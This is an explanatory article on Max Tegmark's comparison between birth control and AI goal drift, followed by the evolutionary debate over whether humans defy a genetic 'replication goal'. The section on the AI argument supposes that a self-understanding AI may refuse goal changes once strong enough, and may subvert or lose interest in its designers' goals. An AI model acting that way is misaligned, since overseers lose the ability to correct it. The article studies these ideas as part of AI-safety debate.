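# Max Tegmark's birth-control analogy for AI goals

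## What Tegmark wrote about birth control, genes and AI

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, lists him as its founder and chair on its *Our people* page. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) is written for general readers and discusses how AI might develop and what that could mean for human life. Chapter 7, on goals, compares birth control with a way AI might go wrong. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet people use contraceptives. Tegmark suggests that an AI that came to understand itself might subvert its designers' goal in much the same way.

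The US National Human Genome Research Institute's glossary entry *Gene* defines a gene as the basic unit of inheritance, passed from parents to offspring and containing the information that specifies physical and biological traits. National Geographic's *Natural Selection* explains that individuals in a population differ in their traits, and those whose traits suit the environment are more likely to survive and reproduce, so their traits become more common over the generations. This process, called natural selection, has no aim and nobody directs it.

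Tegmark nevertheless writes of genes and their "replication goal", by which he means what genes are selected for, making more copies of themselves. This is a metaphor, since genes don't want anything. Richer (2021), in *Will AI Create a New Form of Life?*, a commentary in the journal *Human Ethology*, complained that Tegmark loses sight of the metaphor and confuses a goal that an animal pursues with an end point that a scientist uses to describe a process. Richer gives the example of a swift, which has a goal when it chases insects. If somebody shoots the swift, "it fell to the ground" correctly describes what happened by its end point, but the dead bird was not trying to get there. The complaint is fair, and it applies most strongly to the opening of the chapter, where Tegmark finds goals in light rays and in milk mixing with coffee. The birth-control passage still holds, as long as the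 reader remembers that genes have no wishes for people to disobey.

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and Tegmark uses the word that way. (A September 2026 executive order told US federal agencies to use it for AI of any kind.) Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, so by his definition a superintelligent AI is much better than people at achieving its goals.

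### Rules of thumb, and rebellion against them

In chapter 7, Tegmark leads up to birth control by asking why animals spend so much time sleeping, building homes and fighting over rank if evolution optimized them for replication alone. Some behaviors are easy to explain. Eating, for example, is what he calls a subgoal or instrumental goal, one that helps to achieve another goal, because an animal that starves has no more young. But animals sometimes do these things so much that they reproduce less. Tegmark explains this with "bounded rationality", an idea from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Real agents have limited information, time to think and hardware to think with, so no animal can work out before each act which option would leave the most descendants.

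In Tegmark's account, evolution instead produced "a hodgepodge of heuristic hacks", rules of thumb that usually worked in the animal's environment, such as eating when hungry and avoiding what hurts. People experience these rules as feelings, which often guide their behavior without their noticing. Hunger and thirst keep them alive, lust leads them to procreate, and love and compassion lead them to help others who carry their genes and those who help them in return.

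Rules of thumb fail when conditions change. Rats eat poison that tastes delicious, and moths follow a female scent into a glue trap. Tegmark explains in a footnote that many insects fly straight by keeping a fixed angle to a bright light. This works well if the light is the Sun, but if it is a nearby candle flame, the same rule makes them spiral into it. In humans, a craving for calories has contributed to an obesity epidemic. Evolution also left people with a desire for sex rather than a desire to become sperm or egg donors, although donation can produce more babies for less effort. In each case, the animal or person is still following the old rule and hasn't decided to defy anything.

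Tegmark then writes that when feelings work against having babies, the reason is not always accident or trickery: "our brain can rebel against our genes and their replication goal quite deliberately". His first example is contraception, which Richard Dawkins had used in a similar way long before. He adds suicide and the celibate life of a priest, monk or nun as more extreme examples.

He gives two slightly different explanations for the rebellion. One is that people are loyal only to their feelings and have none about their genes, which for most of history they did not know they had. The other is that people now understand what genes are selected for and find it "rather banal and easy to ignore". For example, a person who realizes why lust exists but does not want to raise fifteen children may use birth control and still enjoy the intimacy. Someone who realizes why sugar tastes good may likewise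 choose a drink with a zero-calorie sweetener.

Loyalty to feelings would be enough on its own to explain birth control. A couple who don't want a third child can buy condoms without having heard of Darwin. They are following their own wishes, and it is hard to call that a revolt against a goal they have recognized as their genes'. Only the second explanation depends on understanding. Yet Tegmark's argument about AI requires understanding, because the trouble he describes starts once the machine knows what it is.

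*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014), an earlier short physics paper, already contains the examples of contraceptives and the sperm donor, and most of the AI argument. In it, Tegmark wrote that Darwin realized our genes had optimized us to pass them on and that, "having understood this", people routinely use contraceptives to subvert the goal. (Darwin did not know that genes existed, as National Geographic points out.) The paper also treats contraception and the taste for sweet food as products of the same rules of thumb. In the book, Tegmark dropped the sentence about Darwin and added the one that distinguishes knowingly subverting a goal from a rule misfiring by accident. He does not keep to this distinction everywhere. In the summary that closes chapter 7, he says only that when feelings conflict with the goal of the genes, people obey their feelings, "as by using birth control",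 which could describe either case.

### The argument about AI

Tegmark returns to birth control some pages later, in a section on what he calls the goal-alignment problem, which is how to make the goals of a very capable AI match those of people. He divides the problem into making an AI learn our goals, adopt them and retain them. *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017), an excerpt that the Future of Life Institute published in August 2017, reprints this part of the chapter.

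Learning people's goals is hard for a machine because people leave so much unsaid. If a passenger asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible and the car takes the request literally, the passenger will arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". Researchers therefore try to have machines infer goals from what people do, but behaviour is also ambiguous. A firefighter who runs into a burning house and comes out with a baby presumably values the baby's life, but her actions alone don't rule out that she went in because she was cold.

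Adopting a goal is a further step after understanding it. An AI could know exactly what its designers want without sharing their aim, just as most people know what their least favourite politician wants. Tegmark worries that while an AI is weak enough for people to rewrite its goals, it may be too limited to understand human goals. By the time it understands those goals, it may be strong enough to refuse the change. If the AI improves quickly, the time between these two stages could be days or hours. He mentions one possible solution, "corrigibility", which means building an AI that does not care if people switch it off and alter its goals.

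Even if all that works, the AI might not keep the same goal after it becomes far more capable. This is the problem of goal retention, and Tegmark first sets out an argument by Steve Omohundro, a physicist and AI researcher, that it solves itself. Suppose an agent has a utility function U, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and could rewrite itself to have V instead. It can only use U to compare the two futures. With V, it would pursue whatever V rates highly, which will usually score badly on U, so it keeps U and guards it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. Judged by its original love of books, that is worse than doing nothing. Tegmark similarly asks readers whether they would accept a brain implant that raised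 their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill the people they love.

Tegmark wrote that this became a cornerstone of the hope for "friendly AI", a term from the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for AI whose goals are aligned with ours. On this view, once an AI is friendly, it is guaranteed to try its best to stay friendly. Omohundro had made a weaker claim. He wrote in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, that "almost all systems" would protect their utility functions, and in the talk he listed exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that rewards it for having a different one, or it might delete parts of a very large function to save storage. It might also give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals know, in order to deter them.

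Tegmark's objection, which is not on that list, is that an AI's goals may change as it becomes more intelligent. He points out that children's goals change as they grow up and become much more intelligent, and that few adults are motivated by watching *Teletubbies*. He also sees possible hints that more intelligent people change their goals more readily, though he offers no study to support this. In the mechanism he proposes, a capable AI will try to improve its picture of the world, because almost any goal is easier to reach with an accurate one. The better picture may then show the AI that its goal was confused from the start.

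Tegmark gives the example of an AI that people program to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and their consciousness, and discovers that souls don't exist. "Now what?" Tegmark asks, but he doesn't answer. By faithfully pursuing its goal, the AI has learned that the goal refers to nothing. He thinks a more respectable goal, such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life, could turn out to be just as undefined.

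Tegmark next argues that an AI that models the world will probably model itself too. It would then understand that people had given it its goal, and might "disregard or subvert" that goal as people use birth control to subvert the goal their genes gave them. In this analogy, the goal of protecting human values that we program into a friendly AI "becomes the machine's genes". Once the AI understands itself well enough, it may find that goal as banal as people find compulsive reproduction, and look for loopholes in its programming. Unlike the goal in the heaven example, this one is well defined, but the AI loses interest in it.

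Tegmark's analogy is incomplete because he says what corresponds to genes in a machine but never says what corresponds to the feelings that people are loyal to instead of their genes. Whether the analogy carries over to AI depends a good deal on what that second counterpart is. Richer found the line about the machine's genes thin because it gives one example of what such a gene might be for, but no general account of what it would be.

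Tegmark asks the reader to imagine being a self-improving robot built by ants, one that shares their goals and helps them build bigger and better anthills. In time the robot reaches the intelligence and understanding that the reader has now. Tegmark then asks whether you would spend the rest of your days on anthills, or develop a taste for questions the ants cannot comprehend and find a way to override the urge to protect ants that they built into you. If you would override it, a superintelligent AI might find human goals equally dull. The story is effective, but partly because readers who imagine being the robot bring their own boredom and curiosity to it, and it is disputed whether a machine would have either.

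### Common misreadings

Tegmark uses birth control to illustrate how an AI might subvert its goal. He uses a separate example to illustrate subgoals, the idea that an AI with a harmless goal will also seek to survive and gather resources. In that example, a robot in a simple computer game has the single goal of bringing sheep from a pasture to a barn before a wolf eats them. The robot has a reason to preserve itself, because it saves no more sheep if it runs into a bomb. It also has reason to explore, because there may be a shorter path, and to pick up a potion that makes it run faster and a gun that can shoot the wolf. These subgoals all help the robot save sheep, whereas an AI that subverted its goal as people do with birth control would stop trying to save them.

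Curiosity, one of the robot's subgoals, connects the two ideas. In the closing summary of chapter 7, Tegmark says that curiosity may prevent a superintelligent AI from retaining the goals people give it, whereas self-preservation and the pursuit of resources may cause trouble for humans directly. An AI that learns about the world to pursue its goal could lose that goal as a result.

Tegmark describes what an AI might do rather than predicting what it will do. He writes that it will "perhaps" choose to subvert its goal, that it "may" find the goal banal, and that "it's not obvious that it will not" find a way around it. He allows that somebody may yet design a self-improving AI that keeps human-friendly goals forever, but claims that nobody knows how to build one or whether it can be done. That uncertainty is enough for his argument against the view that an AI is guaranteed to keep its goals.

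The robot in the ant story has nothing against ants. Tegmark makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's: "The real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence".

Tegmark does not describe birth control as a catastrophe for the genes. He writes that people who exploit their own reward mechanisms sometimes come to harm, as in heroin addiction, but that the human gene pool "has thus far survived just fine". He concludes only that feelings now ultimately determine human behaviour, which is therefore not strictly optimized for the survival of the species. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* on Overcoming Bias, that evolution has not stopped.

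## The evolutionary reasoning behind the analogy

Others had described contraception as a revolt against our genes before Tegmark did, and earlier writers disagreed about what the example illustrates. The biologist Richard Dawkins took it as evidence that people can rebel against their genes. A group of evolutionary psychologists thought no rebellion was needed, because people never had the goal of spreading their genes.

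### Dawkins on rebellion

Dawkins (1976) ended *Memes*, the last chapter of the first edition of *The Selfish Gene*, with the words "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." Replicators are things that copy themselves, and Dawkins meant both genes and memes, his word for the tunes, ideas and habits that spread from brain to brain by imitation. He based this hope on human foresight. Natural selection favours whatever copies itself best now, even where everyone would do better in the long run by cooperating, but people can imagine the long run and work out together how to make cooperation last. He mainly had in mind a moral rebellion, in favour of altruism.

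Dawkins mentions contraception in a note he added to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, in answer to critics. Steven Rose, Leon Kamin and Richard Lewontin had attacked him and the biologist Edward O. Wilson in *Not in Our Genes* (1984). They argued that Dawkins and Wilson ought to believe that biology fixes what brains do, which would make much nasty behaviour innate and make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a crime. To avoid this conclusion, they said, the two men invoked a free will that lets people defy their genes. Rose and his colleagues called that a return to Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the body.

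Dawkins replied that only his critics thought he was a determinist. He argued that genes have a statistical influence on behaviour, and that other influences can modify, override or reverse that influence. Rose and his colleagues would have to agree that if sexual desire evolved by natural selection, some genes must have influenced it. Yet they presumably had no trouble curbing their desires when society required it, and nobody would call them dualists for that. He wrote that our brains are independent enough of our genes to rebel against them, and that "we do so in a small way every time we use contraception".

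This answers the charge of dualism, because it requires only that more than one thing influences what people do. But it does not show that contraception is a rebellion against genes. Genes presumably have some statistical influence on both the wish for sex and the wish to avoid a baby, so a couple on the pill may be acting on two wishes that genes helped to shape.

### What the goal of a gene means

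In the chapter on memes, Dawkins warned readers not to think of genes as conscious agents. He explained that when biologists say genes are trying to increase their numbers, they mean that the genes whose effects we see tend to be those that behave in ways that increase their numbers. In *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, Dawkins (1981) gave the example of maternal care. Genes that make mothers look after their young are likely to survive in the bodies of those young, while genes that make mothers neglect them tend to end up in dead infants. Genes for care therefore become common over the generations without any gene trying to bring that about.

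"The pill thwarts the goal of our genes" can be translated in the same way, without mentioning a goal or losing any facts. It means roughly that genes contributing to sexual desire are common because people who had them used to leave more children, and that a couple on the pill will probably pass on fewer copies than they otherwise would.

The philosopher Mary Midgley did not believe that Dawkins kept to his own translation. Her paper *Gene-juggling* (1979) begins, "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous." She accepted that a metaphor can become a scientific model once the parts that don't apply are removed. Biologists, for example, talk of mechanisms in the body without implying an inventor. With selfish genes, the part to remove is conscious motive, but Midgley argued that Dawkins needed it to get from selfish genes to selfish people. She quoted his advice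 to teach generosity "because we are born selfish", and complained that he never explained who the "we" are that have escaped these forces and can turn against them.

Dawkins answered angrily that biologists define selfishness by its effects. An entity is altruistic if it raises another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite. By this definition, an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded nearby saplings less, though nobody thinks oaks have feelings. He pointed out that physicists likewise speak of particles with charm. He even insisted that his description of people as "robot vehicles" for their genes was literally true, given the right definitions.

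Dawkins has the better argument about genes, but his argument about people is weaker. He admitted in the reply that if he called an elephant selfish, he would have to keep saying which sense he meant, since an elephant might really have selfish feelings. The line about being born selfish applies the word to humans a page or so before the book defines "selfish". Dawkins's 1989 note identifies Midgley's "we" with our brains.

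Dawkins offered no technical definition of "rebel", and it is difficult to see what a good one would be. If an animal rebels whenever its behaviour reduces the number of copies of its genes, then a moth that spirals into a candle is a rebel, and people are not alone on earth in rebelling. To exclude the moth, rebellion has to mean knowing what genes are selected for and acting against it, which brings in motives that Dawkins had been careful to keep out of his definitions.

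### Desire without a goal of reproducing

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* dates the modern field to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby joined another anthropologist, Donald Symons, at the University of California, Santa Barbara. All three denied that people strive, even unconsciously, to reproduce as much as possible.

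Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, distinguished a trait that is an adaptation from behaviour that is adaptive now. A trait is an adaptation if past natural selection shaped it to serve some function. Behaviour is adaptive now if it promotes reproduction in present conditions. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it still benefits us. An adaptation may even correlate with having fewer offspring. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave fewer young than healthy ones, because they were the sickest to begin with.

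Some of our ancestors felt more sexual desire than others, partly because of their genes. Sex often led to pregnancy, so people with more desire tended to have more children, and the genes that contributed to it spread. That makes desire an adaptation. It responds to things like a partner's looks and touch, not to the chance of conceiving. The pill greatly reduces that chance without changing a partner's looks or touch, so desire persists. Desire is still an adaptation because of how it evolved, but it now leads to fewer births. Taking the pill isn't an adaptation, since our ancestors didn't have it.

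Symons objected even to describing such behaviour as "off track", because fitness-maximizing is not built into the human brain as a general aim and no designer intended it to be. He compared a mind whose only rule was "have as many offspring as you can" to a chess program whose only rule was "win".

In the best-known statement of this view, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) described organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation-executer acts on traits that aided reproduction in the past, without aiming at reproduction itself. Fitness here means inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring and its effect on the offspring of relatives, weighted by relatedness. In their example, a woman called Susan salts her eggs. They thought researchers should ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it fitted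 the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. They thought it a mistake to ask how salting the eggs increases Susan's fitness. Where people do pursue goals, these are likely to be immediate, such as staying warm or protecting a baby.

Desire explains why couples on the pill keep having sex, but it doesn't explain why they take the pill, which requires planning. Symons accepted that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) points to the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families average more than ten children. Hardly anyone else has shown interest in copying them. Tooby and Cosmides thought planning was also an evolved ability, but one that works towards more immediate goals than having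 children, such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction. A couple who put off having a baby until they can afford a house are planning in this way.

Even the decision to have a small family might come from an old mechanism that responds to the wrong cue. Tooby and Cosmides thought this idea promising and credited it to the researchers Paul Turke and Patricia Draper. A prosperous woman who lives far from her relatives may feel poor, because her mind judges her resources more by how much family she has around her than by her money, and so she may have fewer children than she could support. Tooby and Cosmides offered no data for this, but if the idea is right, her choice is more like the moth's mistake than a defiance of her genes.

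### The case for studying fitness now

Other researchers, many of them in human behavioural ecology, preferred to study how behaviour affects reproduction today, partly because they could count living children but could not observe the Pleistocene. Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote at the head of their paper, called explaining present behaviour by past advantages a very weak method. He argued that widespread behaviours affect inclusive fitness today, and that any biological explanation of them must rest on those effects. He thought that people could read their social situation and work out, with reasonable certainty, what would maximize their fitness.

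Robin Dunbar suggested that a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, could produce very different customs in different places. His claim was about how behaviour affects the spread of genes, not that genes determine behaviour. Symons discusses a study of this kind by Crook and Crook, which compared the reproduction of Tibetans who practised polyandry, where a woman has several husbands, with that of Tibetans who did not. They concluded that the custom promotes fitness in some of the conditions Tibetans have faced.

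From this point of view, contraception is not obviously a failure to reproduce. Parents who space their births and put more into each child might end up with more descendants than parents who have all the babies they can, and a researcher would have to count descendants to find out. Turke, who defended the approach, warned that it is hard to know whether an imagined alternative would have done better, because we can't easily imagine all the constraints on it.

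Tooby and Cosmides replied that a mind of the sort Hughes described could not exist. Fitness lies in the distant future, so nobody can observe it when deciding what to do. A mind has to rely on cues that went along with fitness in the past, and the same cue may mean something different in another environment. For most of human history, children who grew up in close contact were usually relatives, and people seem to have evolved a sexual indifference to those they grew up with. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together from infancy, and these children grew up with no sexual interest in each other, even though they would have been suitable partners.

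They conceded that the human population had grown from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, so people must on the whole have been reproducing very successfully. They attributed this to better food production and public health, which could hide the failure of many other mechanisms. Symons added that if people do behave adaptively, something in the brain must be responsible, but counting their children will not reveal what it is. That is a fair objection to studying minds this way, but it does not make the counts wrong. If contraception turned out to increase people's descendants in the long run, it would be a bad example for both Dawkins and Symons.

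### Yudkowsky's posts of 2007

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the example to readers interested in AI with two blog posts in 2007. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he took the title and main idea from Tooby and Cosmides, and credited them. He illustrated the idea with the taste for sugar and fat, which were scarce fifty thousand years ago. Someone deliberately trying to maximize inclusive fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky compared the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw just because its designer wanted it to turn screws.

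Yudkowsky's second post, *Thou Art Godshatter*, turns to birth control. Before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness, and the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it could produce a child. He asked why evolution did not produce creatures that care only about fitness and so would never have invented condoms. He answered that animals enjoyed food and sex long before their descendants could plan, and those descendants used planning to get more of what they already enjoyed. Evolution cannot redesign a brain from scratch as a programmer might rewrite a program. He called the result "a thousand shards of desire".

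Yudkowsky thus adopted the claim that no rebellion is needed. He added that when people learn about evolution, they ask where the fun would be in obsessing over fitness, which is close to Tegmark's remark that the replication goal is banal. But in his account, people wanted other things long before they learned what genes are selected for, so the discovery changed little. He disagreed on one point with Tooby and Cosmides, who had written that a goal like maximizing fitness is probably impossible to build into any computational system. He thought a mind with only that goal was possible in principle, but that evolution had no practical way of producing one.

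Neither post discusses AI, though *Thou Art Godshatter* uses terms from the field, such as reward signals and reinforcement learning. Later posts that link to it include *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* (2018) and *Alignment By Default* (2020), and the Alignment Forum's *Adaptation Executors* page quotes the sentence from Tooby and Cosmides. Through these links and quotations, writers on AI picked up the example of a mind that never acquired the goal it was selected for. Tegmark uses birth control to illustrate a different problem, in which a machine adopts its designers' goal and later abandons it.

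## Whether humans have defeated an evolutionary goal

Tegmark's comparison works only if genes had something like a replication goal and people have stopped serving it. Critics have disputed both points, and some add that any success people have had in defeating that goal may not last.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, denies that reproduction was ever the goal of natural selection. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he argues that selection favours traits, such as pale wings, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them.

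To show this, Sotala imagines breeding peppered moths because he happens to like pale ones. He simplifies the genetics to a single gene with a light version and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies, for a total of 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. He lets a moth breed if it looks pale enough to him. All 36 of the lightest moths pass, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest, since other genes or the surroundings may also affect colour. If each of these 80 moths passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the light version is 5,400 divided by the original 120, or 45. For the dark version it is 2,600 divided by 80, or 32.5.

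Sotala chose pale moths throughout and did not need to know either number. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. Whatever a breeder selects has the higher fitness by definition, so it seems odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness.

The same arithmetic applies to selection by birds. In England, pale moths were better hidden from birds until factory soot gave dark moths the advantage. Cleaner air later gave it back to the pale ones. Selection can even lower the average fitness of a species. Sotala cites an example from a textbook in which some bushes evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and replace them. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade each other and spend so much energy on wood that they bear less fruit than the bushes did.

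In the first reply under the essay, a reader accepts most of the biology and agrees that calling fitness the objective is "somewhat sloppy shorthand", but doesn't think the breeder and the birds are alike. The breeder picks a colour on a whim and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce. In nature, dark moths spread because dark wings help them survive and reproduce in the environment they already live in. This seems right, because survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured pale wings, then dark, then pale again, whereas Sotala has to treat each change as a new target picked more or less at random.

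The reader also thinks the analogy with AI still works without the shorthand. People still have the drives that selection gave their ancestors, but in modern conditions those drives lead to fewer children. Sotala replied that he agreed with this weaker claim. He objected to the stronger claim, which he thought many writers imply, that people now do things completely divorced from what evolution selected them for.

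Another problem with Tegmark's phrase "replication goal" is that selection favours traits that spread to new individuals, not copies of DNA as such. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that an animal could carry several spare copies of its genome in every cell with almost no disadvantage, yet animals generally don't. Many people want children who take after them, so what selection favours is closer to what people want than the word "replication" suggests.

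### Family limitation before modern contraception

Sotala disputes the stronger claim by arguing that people have always limited their families, including by killing or neglecting babies. He relies on *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different societies treat children. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children because parents constantly moving through dangerous jungle could not look after them all. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and left any others in the jungle. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide.

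The desire for sex was therefore never enough to produce surviving children. Parents also had to want a child and want to look after it. Sotala treats these as separate evolved desires, which people weigh against everything else they care about. The result depends on circumstances. Foragers, whose children are a burden for years, have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have large ones. Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning modern people to the ways of foragers. If so, the evolved way of weighing these desires would produce today's small families. Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 78 per cent of people had children or wanted them, and 22 per cent did neither.

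These examples show that people deliberately limited their families long before the pill, at least if recent foragers are a fair guide to ancient ones. But they don't show that doing so has the same effect on reproduction now. A forager who can carry only one small child may raise more survivors by abandoning a newborn than by trying to keep both. A couple in a rich country are very unlikely to lose their first child because they had a second.

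Human behavioural ecologists had raised the possibility that having fewer children leads to more descendants in later generations, and researchers have tested it. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2019) reviews the evidence. A study of men in New Mexico found that the number of grandchildren rose almost linearly with the number of children. Another study, in an industrialized population, found that the genetic influences on number of children and number of grandchildren were identical. People in modern societies who have fewer children therefore leave fewer descendants, at least as far as grandchildren.

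There is also evidence that an old drive can persist while contraception removes its effect. In many traditional societies, men of high status have more children. In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), Pérusse tested whether this still holds in a representative sample of men from an industrial society. Status did not correlate with how many children the men had, but it accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variance in their "potential fertility", which Pérusse estimated from how often they had sex. He concluded that high-status men would have had substantially more children without contraception and monogamy. In *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, Kanazawa found the same pattern in a large American sample. Wealthy men had more partners and more sex than poor men, but no more children.

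The 62 per cent figure calls for some caution, because how often a man has sex is a rough guide to how many children he would have had without contraception. A man who often has sex with his wife can't father more children than she can bear. Pérusse also blames both contraception and monogamy, and his figure does not separate their effects. Still, the results fit Sotala's picture of people who want much the same things as their ancestors did. They also fit the weaker claim he accepted, because the same behaviour no longer leads to more children.

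### Human numbers and human aims

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI, thinks humans are an evolutionary success, contrary to what the birth-control example suggests. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he proposes measuring evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes. He estimates that humans score more than ten thousand times as high as a typical great ape species. The UN (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion that year and expected it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that died out, but we haven't found any.

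The commenter TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Suppose gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A will spread until every member of the species has it, even if the species then dies out, and gene B will disappear. Cannell answered, correctly, that selection also works between groups and between species, but TekhneMakre argued that this has shaped humans far less than competition between genes has.

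*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) continued the argument between Cannell and TekhneMakre. Cannell accepted that most individuals do not consciously try to maximize their inclusive fitness, but found this uninteresting because in many species most individuals never reproduce. TekhneMakre replied that the important question is whether people would have had more children if they had tried. For many people the answer is obviously yes. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise a child avoid conceiving one. Cannell pointed to men who go to great lengths to father children by donation, some even committing serious crimes, but these men are famous because they are so unusual.

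TekhneMakre also explained the large human population. People develop technology for their own reasons, and it makes them more powerful and, for a time, more numerous. A species can therefore become very numerous even if few of its members are trying to spread their genes. By the end of the exchange, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made sense to call humans "misaligned with evolution", because evolution does not plan and has no utility function, but still held that a process that selected strongly for one thing had produced minds that pursue another.

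Contraceptive use is a better guide to what people are trying to do than population size. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) reports that the number of people using modern contraceptives rose from 552 million in 1994 to 871 million in 2024. Of the women aged 15 to 49 who wanted to avoid pregnancy, nearly 78 per cent used a modern method, up from about 70 per cent. More than 250 million others wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using a modern method.

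Women worldwide had 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition as of autumn 2026. A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and more than two thirds of people live in countries below that level. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, the average is below 1.0.

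The world average is uncertain because many countries don't register every birth. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists estimates from 2.2 to 2.29 and a researcher's argument that all of them are too high. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably already below replacement, according to their paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They found that most of the fall was in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, and that none of the usual explanations accounts for this. They suggest that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none. The blog's own comment is that birth control, whose real availability has spread slowly, may explain more than they allow.

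Hundreds of millions of people use contraception to avoid pregnancy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people try to have as many descendants as possible. But using contraception doesn't mean they reject having children, since a woman with an implant may be planning to have two in her thirties. The UN figures also don't measure how many people are knowingly defying their genes, as rebellion in Tegmark's sense requires.

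One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* judged humans to be "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum" at producing babies. This reasonably describes the evidence and explains why Cannell can call humans a success while TekhneMakre calls them a failure.

### Selection for larger families

Hanson objects that *Life 3.0* treats the rebellion as settled. In his Overcoming Bias review, he wrote that evolution is still going on and, given enough time, can weed out the people most inclined to rebel. People who want no children leave none, so if the inclination to have children is partly genetic, each generation will descend mostly from people who had more of it.

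The breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how a herd will change, gives a rough idea of the speed:

response = heritability × selection differential

The response is how much a trait's average changes in one generation. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. A heritability of 0.2 for family size means that a fifth of the variation between people is genetic, not that genes decide a fifth of any one woman's family. The selection differential is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus its average among everyone.

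In a hypothetical country, women have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.6. (Variance measures how widely family sizes are spread around the average.) If a researcher asked the children how many children their mothers had, the average answer would be higher than 1.6, because four children would report each family of four and nobody would report a family of none. The difference, called the selection differential, is the variance divided by the mean, or 1.6 / 1.6 = 1, so the children would report an average of 2.6. With a heritability of 0.2, the next generation would have 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 more children per woman, raising the average to 1.8. If the variance rose in step with the mean, the average would reach 2.0 a generation later and 2.2 the generation after that. Three generations take about ninety years, so selection would bring fertility back above replacement within a century,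 provided that nothing else changed.

Collins and Page applied this equation to UN population forecasts. They collected heritability estimates from family and twin studies. Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share fewer genes, and infer a genetic influence if identical twins have more similar family sizes. Most estimates for modern populations were between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish women, heritability was close to zero before birth rates began their long fall, and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. This makes sense if selection had already removed most of the relevant genetic differences under the old conditions. Once people could choose how many children to have, differences in how much they wanted children could matter more.

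They also cite research on the DNA of unrelated people, which found that common genetic variants affect how many children people have. A later study of 31,396 people from six countries suggested that the genes involved may differ between countries. This would make long-range forecasting harder, because a gene associated with large families in one setting may not be in another.

For their main forecast, Collins and Page assumed a heritability of 0.3 and a Poisson distribution of family sizes, in which the variance equals the mean. The selection differential is then one child however low fertility falls, so the model adds about 0.3 children per generation in countries that have completed the move to small families. Their median forecast for the end of the century was 2.21 children per woman worldwide, compared with 1.82 under the UN's method. For Europe it was 2.46, compared with 1.83. They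 expected a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, rather than 11.3 billion.

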